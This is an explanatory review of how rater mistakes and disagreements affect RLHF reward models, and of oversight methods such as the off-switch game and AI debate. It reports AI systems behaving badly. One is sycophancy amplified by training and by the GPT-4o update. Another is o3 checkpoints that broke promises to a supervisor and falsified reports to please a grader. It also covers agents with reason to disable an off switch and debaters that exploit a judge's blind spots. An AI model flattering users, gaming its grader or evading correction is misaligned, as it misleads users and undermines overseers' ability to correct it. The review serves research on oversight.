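Few people have a reward that gives 90 points and then takes away 100, but a flexible algorithm might still infer one because it fits the behaviour equally well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest restricting the possible rewards, which could remove such cases if the person's true reward remains among them. They distinguish ambiguity, where several rewards fit the behaviour even if the model of the person is right, from misspecification, where that model is wrong. A more accurate account of human bias reduces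 misspecification but may not reduce ambiguity.

### From sequences of actions to pairs of replies

A rater usually chooses between two finished replies. If the developer treats each reply as a single step, there is no discount rate to get wrong and no uncertainty about how one step leads to the next. Both problems return when raters compare records of AI agents working through long tasks.

Comparisons also make it easier to know what a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

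Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of this error with robots learning routes across lava. The median loss was zero for every type, and some errors helped as often as they hurt. In the worst type, the person couldn't choose the best route, and the person's real options only partly overlapped with the robot's list. The robot lost 2.1 points on average in this case, compared with at most 0.23 for the other types. For example, a person whose only options are two terrible routes might pick the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list has even less lava, the robot will conclude that the person likes lava.

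When a rater is shown two replies, the developer knows which options were available. But a rater who reads only the first reply is in the same position as the shopper.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to raters if we treat each pair of replies as a situation and each click as an action. Skalse and Abate's proof about small changes in behaviour also has a close parallel in comparisons, because a tiny change in almost evenly split choices can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose a rater with little medical knowledge has a β of 0.05, and an accurate reply is 1 point better than an inaccurate one. The rater will pick the accurate reply 51.2% of the time. If the other reply's confident tone reduces this to 48.8%, the developer will infer that the inaccurate reply is better. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of 48.8% more precise. The risk of this error is therefore greatest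 on questions that raters can barely judge, even if the answers matter a great deal.

Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem can also apply to a single comparison. Suppose a rater has a β of 0.5 and the true gap between two replies is 2. The rater picks the better reply 73% of the time, so a developer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1. If we know the gap is at most 3 in either direction, c is about 0.037 and the theorem limits the error to 2.1 points, while the actual error is 1 point. But the theorem assumes a unique answer, and a modern reward model has a vast number of parameters, many different settings of which can produce the same scores. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for those parameters.

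### Evidence beyond the choices

A developer can learn more about the rater who picks longer replies by controlling what the replies contain. Suppose the developer pads a reply with sentences that repeat earlier ones, and raters pick the padded version 88% of the time. At β = 1, padding adds 2 points. This experiment separates the effect of length from that of accuracy, which the original choices may not have done. But it doesn't show whether raters would want a chatbot to pad its answers. To learn that, the developer needs another kind of evidence, and each kind requires its own normative assumption.

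| Evidence | Sign of a mistake | Sign of a value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Picks a longer reply that is wrong | Prefers length only when both replies are right | The rater is trying to find the right answer |
| Reasons given before choosing | "I want the most accurate one" | "I want all the options explained" | The rater knows their reasons and reports them honestly |
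| Later reflection | Withdraws the choice after noticing the padding | Stands by it | Careful judgements reflect values better than quick ones |

Questions with known answers are the strongest evidence for factual tasks. If a rater is trying to be correct and repeatedly picks long, wrong replies, length is causing mistakes. Like the calibration of β, this test requires a known goal, so its results may not carry over to tasks where the goal is unknown. A rater who is misled by length on factual questions may still sincerely want a longer reply when asking for advice.

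Stated reasons apply to more choices than regret does. *Normative assumptions* starts by assuming that people are right when they say they regret something, and considers extending this assumption to their other statements. But if a rater says they want more options explained and still picks replies padded with repetition, the stated reason doesn't explain the choice.

Asking raters to reflect on their choices could settle many cases that their reasons leave open. The developer could show the rater that they chose the longer reply in all 1,000 pairs, including some where the longer reply contained an error, and ask whether they would change any of those choices. But the rater's answer depends on how the developer presents the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard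 rule of rationality. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who offers only the case against long replies may therefore create the regret they are trying to measure. Giving raters arguments for both sides, in random order, would make this easier to detect.

Two raters could make identical choices that reward padding, and one might later regret this while the other stands by it. Subtracting the same length bonus from both raters' choices would correct the first rater's mistake but override the second rater's preference.

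## Do rater errors and disagreements cancel out in training?

Developers usually collect many choices from raters and expect the mistakes to cancel out, rather than correcting them one at a time. This works only if the mistakes are independent.

Suppose reply A is 1 point better than reply B and each rater has a β of 1, so each picks A 73% of the time. With 100 votes, A's share will usually land between 64% and 82%. With 10,000, it will usually land between 72% and 74%, and the inferred gap will be very close to 1 point. But more votes won't remove an error that raters share, such as favoring longer replies, or resolve a disagreement about what makes a reply good.

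Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that rater errors cancel out if they are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every reply. Standard training then ranks replies by their average value to raters. The dispute is about how much of the variation in raters' choices meets these conditions.

### One reward for raters who disagree

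Much of the disagreement in ratings may come from hidden context, which is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term to cover differences between raters, differences in the standard they apply, facts that only the rater knows, and ordinary mistakes.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

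This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A by 0.1, 40% prefer reply B by 1.0, and everyone always picks the reply they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted with β = 1 puts A ahead by about 0.4. But B has the higher average value:

0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

The developer can't tell this from the votes, because they would be the same if all the raters felt equally strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

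The result would be better if these raters made mistakes. With β at 1, the 60% would pick A only 52% of the time, because they barely prefer it, while the 40% would pick B 73% of the time. B would then win 58% of the comparisons, and the reward model would score it 0.31 above A, close to the true difference. A wins only if β is above about 16. The problem is most serious when a difference is easy to see but matters little to most people. For example, a wealthy student may hardly care about a paragraph on grants but still reliably choose the reply without it.

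With more than two replies, standard training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Training then ranks B first, with a Borda count of 70% to A's 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

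| Reply | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. A would have come first if C had not been in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends partly on which replies the developer included, and raters who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences.

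It's debatable whether average value is a better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average does. This hurts the low-income students, but it would also limit the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous demands.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each reply, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

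P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using an ordinary bell curve. If A's average is 1 point higher, A wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. The model can thus attribute a close vote to disagreement rather than to a small difference in quality. A single pair of replies can't separate these explanations, so the model has to learn the spreads from patterns across many comparisons.

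They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which standard a rater had used. The researchers then gave the model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher.

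| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using average scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using near-worst scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its predicted range, so a reply did badly if it would score very low by either standard. Predicting a range reduced the problem only when they used this cautious score.

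That caution is appropriate for jailbreaks because developers want avoiding serious harm to take priority over being helpful. It could backfire in the Pell Grants example, because a reply that greatly helps a few people and mildly annoys the rest also gets a wide range of scores. A developer can use the model to detect that people or standards conflict over a reply, but not to find out who disagrees or decide whose view should count.

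It can also estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. In the version with an average and a spread, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness choices and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness choices. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both. The lower figure would be a useful warning for a developer who had unknowingly mixed two standards.

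### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand and could assign more than one cause to each. The most common causes included:

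| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the categories describe how the replies differed, not why raters chose as they did, so a disagreement about length could still come from a mistake. And because two replies nearly always differ in length or formatting, a researcher could find a sensible cause for a disagreement that arose by chance.

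Kirk's *Putting the H Back in RLHF* distinguishes disagreements between people from people's disagreements with themselves. Developers can't tell the two apart in most datasets, because doing so requires several raters for each pair of responses and repeat judgments from the same raters.

Standard reward models favoured one reply about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a random pair of replies that divided raters as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Standard models scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method scored 55% and 57%, but was much worse at predicting which reply raters preferred. A modified version, which also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, scored 62% and 58% without that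 loss of accuracy. These distributional models therefore detect some real disagreement, but still miss a lot of it.

### Who disagrees

If raters' disagreements followed social differences such as gender or region, developers could address many of them by recruiting a balanced group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the replies. The ranking of the models changed with the people and the topic. One model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only those in Africa were. When the researchers picked a model using only men's ratings, people who weren't men tended to get one they liked less.

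Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of giving the reply a person liked best of the four on the screen. Random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different model rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

Newer studies suggest that a person's background explains little of their individual judgements. *PluriHarms* (2026), by Li, Mire and colleagues, is the set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed. In it, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm.

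The effect of raters' backgrounds also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports similarly low agreement among raters on toxic comments and chatbot safety (0.27 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Demographics strongly predicted the toxicity ratings but only weakly predicted the safety ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario, and every demographic group was about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait.

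A balanced group of raters still helps, because it prevents the most obvious cases of one group deciding for another, but much of the disagreement would remain. Outsiders also can't easily check how balanced a developer's raters are. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Low disagreement among raters can be misleading too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every reply offered is secular, raters have to choose on some other basis, and the dataset doesn't show that they disagree about religion.

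Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Preferred values varied widely within each country, but the English replies of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of respondents. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Developers can therefore uncover some hidden disagreement by asking models for diverse replies, without recruiting more raters.

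### Reversing labels at random

Wu, whose raters had rarely noticed swapped choices, also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, reversed the labels on a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the resulting data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen reply's score exceeds the rejected reply's in a separate test set. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing about 33% did so for Gemma. But DeBERTa still ranked most pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

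The choice formula explains why these measures differ. If 73% of raters prefer reply A and the developer reverses 30% of the labels at random, about 59% of the labels still favour A. The best-fitting gap falls from 1 to 0.37, but A keeps the higher score until half the labels are reversed.

Wu presents the small change in accuracy as a warning that standard checks can miss corrupted data. It is also good evidence for people who defend noisy raters, since most rankings stayed the same when 30% of the labels were reversed. But the damage wasn't negligible, because DeBERTa trained on those labels ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels.

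Which labels were wrong mattered a lot. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently. When Wu reversed the 30% that were the closest calls, it ranked 40% differently, and both reward models lost nearly all their margin. This is worrying because people are more likely to make mistakes on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas raters who were guessing would get about half of them right. The experiment is more like a case where raters share an error on hard questions, such as always choosing the more confident reply when the facts are too difficult to check.

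Wu then tested the corrupted reward models on a more practical task, selecting the best of many answers. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model selected the reply it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected replies. With no labels reversed, the selected replies scored 0.335 higher than a random reply. The improvement shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%, because labels reversed half the time carry no information.

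The corrupted models' own scores did not reveal this. Even at 50%, the score a reward model gave its top-ranked reply kept rising as it ranked more replies, partly because it had learned to score longer replies higher. A developer who watched only that score would think the model was improving.

Wu's results may not hold for commercial reward models, which are much larger and may tolerate more errors. Wu also didn't use the reward models to train a language model. The judge had learned from the original raters, so the test couldn't detect mistakes those raters shared.

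### How optimisation magnifies a shared error

Training a language model to score highly can turn a small bias among raters into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

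new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

Here k is the strength of optimisation, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time before training. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correction, a reward model fitted with β = 1 scores the agreeing reply about 0.4 higher. How often the model agrees after training then depends on how strongly the developer optimises for that score.

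| Strength of optimisation (k) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

When there are many possible replies, the result of training depends more on the highest scores as optimisation gets stronger. Even if replies that correct a false belief score better on average, a few replies that agree with it and score extremely high can push the model towards agreement. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training changes much less, because training has few such replies to reinforce.

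To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or questions the model's own answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimisation magnifies good judgement as well as bad.

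This experiment doesn't show that raters caused the bias, because the researchers started with already trained reward models, which may have been unable to identify the right answers. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's own state could introduce a different shared bias, which training could amplify in the same way.

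Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example above, it is 0.4. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. Horter and colleagues' method for discounting biased choices had a similar weakness, since it worked only when its detector could recognise the bias.

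They also suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because askers may share the misconception in their question. They haven't tested this, but it matters for companies that train on ratings from ordinary users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and three days later OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

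Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

We would expect this from a shared error. If users generally rate agreeable replies too highly, a trial with more users will repeat the mistake their ratings introduced in training. The expert testers could notice a problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

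However, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from users' ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't report a test that isolated each change. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

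It's also unclear whether the users made a mistake. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it. In that case, OpenAI made the error by treating enjoyment as a sign of a good answer, and more careful raters wouldn't fix it. Some users may also have wanted a more supportive chatbot than others did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference."

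### Models that side with the grader

Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so a model can exploit raters' mistakes without any information about raters. But a model might also learn to predict what its grader rewards and optimize for that directly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

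| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with users, company leaders or an invented EU law. Conflicts between the other authorities changed the model's behaviour much less. This difference makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing the documents. The trend varied in strength, though, and the evidence was mixed on two of the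 four main tests.

The study by Højmark and colleagues shows that a model can become more responsive to its beliefs about a grader as training continues. It doesn't measure human rater error, because the grader was an automated scorer and the documents were fictional. If models learned to treat human raters in the same way, they might exploit a weakness they had read about, such as people's trust in confident answers, even if raters had never rewarded them for doing so during training. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that possibility.

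## Do oversight methods work when the judge is biased?

If models can learn what their graders reward, developers need oversight methods that still work when overseers make predictable mistakes. Some methods depend on an AI system letting people correct it, and others use AI systems to help people judge. All of them assume something about how overseers err.

### When an AI agent has a reason to defer

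*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI agent that aims to benefit its overseer but is unsure what the overseer values. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose an agent is considering deleting old files from a user's computer. It estimates an 80% chance that the deletion is worth 1 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −2, because the user may still need the files. Deleting them without asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. An overseer who never errs would allow the deletion only if it were good for the user, so asking first is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average.

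| What the agent does | Agent is 80% sure | Agent is 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Asks an overseer who never errs | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Asks an overseer with β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Asks an overseer who answers at random | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With β = 1, the overseer allows a good deletion 73% of the time and a harmful one 12% of the time. The agent that is 80% sure should ask if the overseer's β is above about 0.5, but the agent that is 98% sure should ask only if it is above about 3.2. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so that zero means perfect rationality.)

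They prove that asking a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than acting. But if the agent is certain what the action is worth, any chance that the overseer will make a mistake is a reason not to ask. They think this is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But it also means that teaching an agent about people's biases can weaken its reason to accept correction. Developers could counter this by making the agent less certain about people's values, though *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful.

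A biased overseer can be worse than a random one. If a confident explanation persuades the overseer to allow every harmful deletion but only half the good ones, the agent that is 80% sure gains nothing by asking. The game also makes the overseer the agent's only source of information about the user's values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The argument also applies only to agents that already aim to benefit the overseer, and a model trained to satisfy a grader may not have that aim.

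### What debate needs from its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns arguing. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number and a few sums without having to count the primes.

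This works only if the judge answers the last question correctly. Alice can choose where to hide her extra prime, so if she knows the judge believes 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), she can use 91 and win, even if the judge is right about every other number below a million. If the judge's errors were random, Alice wouldn't know where to hide the lie, and the developer could correct most of the errors by asking the judge several times.

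Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, giving better judges more weight, training people to judge, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. They treat whether people are good enough judges as an open empirical question.

Some weaknesses of debate would remain even with an excellent judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that the honest debater can't find the flaw to show the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with several different sets of true statements. In a mathematical model of debate, they show that a debater can use this freedom to convey information about an unrelated matter without hurting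 its chance of winning. For example, a debater correctly arguing that one drug is safe could pick facts that also make a rival drug look dangerous. However, their model measures the information in the transcript, not what a real judge would believe.

### A judge who is wrong about 1% of questions

No human judge is right about everything, so researchers have looked for a weaker assumption under which debate would still be safe. One candidate is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

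The judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose there are a million ordinary questions and the judge's error rate on them, ε, is 1%, so the judge answers 10,000 of them incorrectly. A dishonest debater wins by steering the argument to one of those 10,000, and training rewards debaters for winning. If 95% of the trained debaters' final questions come from that group, the judge will be wrong at least 95% of the time, even though a test on ordinary questions would still show 99% accuracy.

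A proposed fix lets Bob, whose job is to refute Alice, overrule the judge. Bob can mark up to a share ε of all questions as ones the judge gets wrong and supply his own answers. When Alice hides her extra prime at 91, Bob marks 91 and answers that it isn't prime. With ideal debaters, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

This protects the judge against Alice's lies but also lets Bob block true claims. If Alice correctly says that there are 78,498 primes below a million, Bob can mark 97 and deny that it is prime. With ε at 1%, he can do this for 10,000 of the numbers below a million, so Alice can't defend any exact count. She could still defend the claim that there are at least 68,000 primes, because 68,498 would remain even if Bob blocked 10,000 of them. The repair therefore works much better for conclusions supported by many independent facts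 than for conclusions that depend on one.

It is also hard to put into practice. Bob can't list every question in advance, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of Bob to mark which questions belong on the list. That copy has to work out beforehand which questions will matter. The developer must also know what ordinary questions look like, to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. The developer could avoid this problem by measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters actually raise, which appear in the transcripts. But the judge may well be wrong about far more than 1% of those questions.

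It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. Developers could apply more time and expertise to a sample of questions and compare the results with the judge's answers. They could also raise ε until debate no longer settles useful questions and then lower it slightly, but that value would reflect what keeps debate useful rather than how often the judge is wrong.

### Choosing the checks at random

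Another way to stop an AI system from steering the judge is to choose some of the checks at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, whatever the AI system says in the schedule's defence.

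With 100 requirements, the organiser needs 299 random checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. But if the organiser wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of checks, and rejects the schedule at the first reported conflict, a perfect schedule will pass all 299 only about 5% of the time. With 10 requirements, 29 checks are enough, and a perfect schedule passes about 75% of the time.

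Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove more general results of this kind and allow the checker's reliability to depend on effort, expertise and fatigue. Their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the error rates supplied, and their simulations involved no human participants. The approach also requires claims that are definitely true or false, so it could help check a schedule but not choose between a blunt reply and a kind one.

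### People who already trust the answer

Experiments show that human judges are far from these ideals. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that study, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone, which looked like evidence that people could find the model's mistakes by questioning it.

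On the factual questions, however, people who answered correctly sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work without scrutinizing the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, and a model gets 70% right on both groups. The person alone scores 55 and the model scores 70, but the combined strategy scores 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82. If the model also gets all 40 of the person's known questions right, the combined strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

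The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also doesn't explain the gains on the study's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. On that task, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who talked to it were right 69%. A group that also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

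In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

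The list didn't help, since people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting all its answers would have been slightly more accurate than weeks of research. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Several said they concluded the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

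Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose research uncovers a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts 75% confident should move to 83% after finding nothing and to 27% after finding a contradiction. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should fall to about 60%. A rise in average confidence on wrong answers therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to whatever supported the AI. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and these may have been unusually misleading. People's research was of some use, since they raised their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong.

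### Where help from AI worked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got better results by using human judgments only where an AI checker had low confidence. When checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the AI checker was right on 87.7% and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

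The researchers then tested different ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing the checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the checker was right but misled people when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the checker was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined method reached 91.3% accuracy. Showing a case for each side made people neither more likely to be misled nor more accurate.

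In a later round, unassisted raters had become much better at the task, and the search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing raters the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The 91.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. The method needs an AI checker whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, so it can't catch mistakes that the checker makes confidently.

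Debate has helped people with strong prior beliefs judge claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether claims were true, talked either to two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or to one arguing a randomly assigned side, and then judged the claims again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

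In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Debate's advantage was large for people with mainstream views (71.1% against 55.9%). For sceptics it was smaller (69.0% against 64.3%) and not statistically significant, so the study gives weaker evidence that debate helps the people whose beliefs were most likely to mislead them.

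The comparisons in these studies are quite different.

| What people saw | Accuracy if they had accepted the AI's answer | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, followed by their own research | 75% | 73–74% |
| Search results and quotations for sentences the AI was unsure about | 60.5% | 75% individually, 85% by majority vote |
| One adviser arguing a random side | About 50% | 60% |
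| Two advisers arguing opposite sides | No single answer to accept | 70% |

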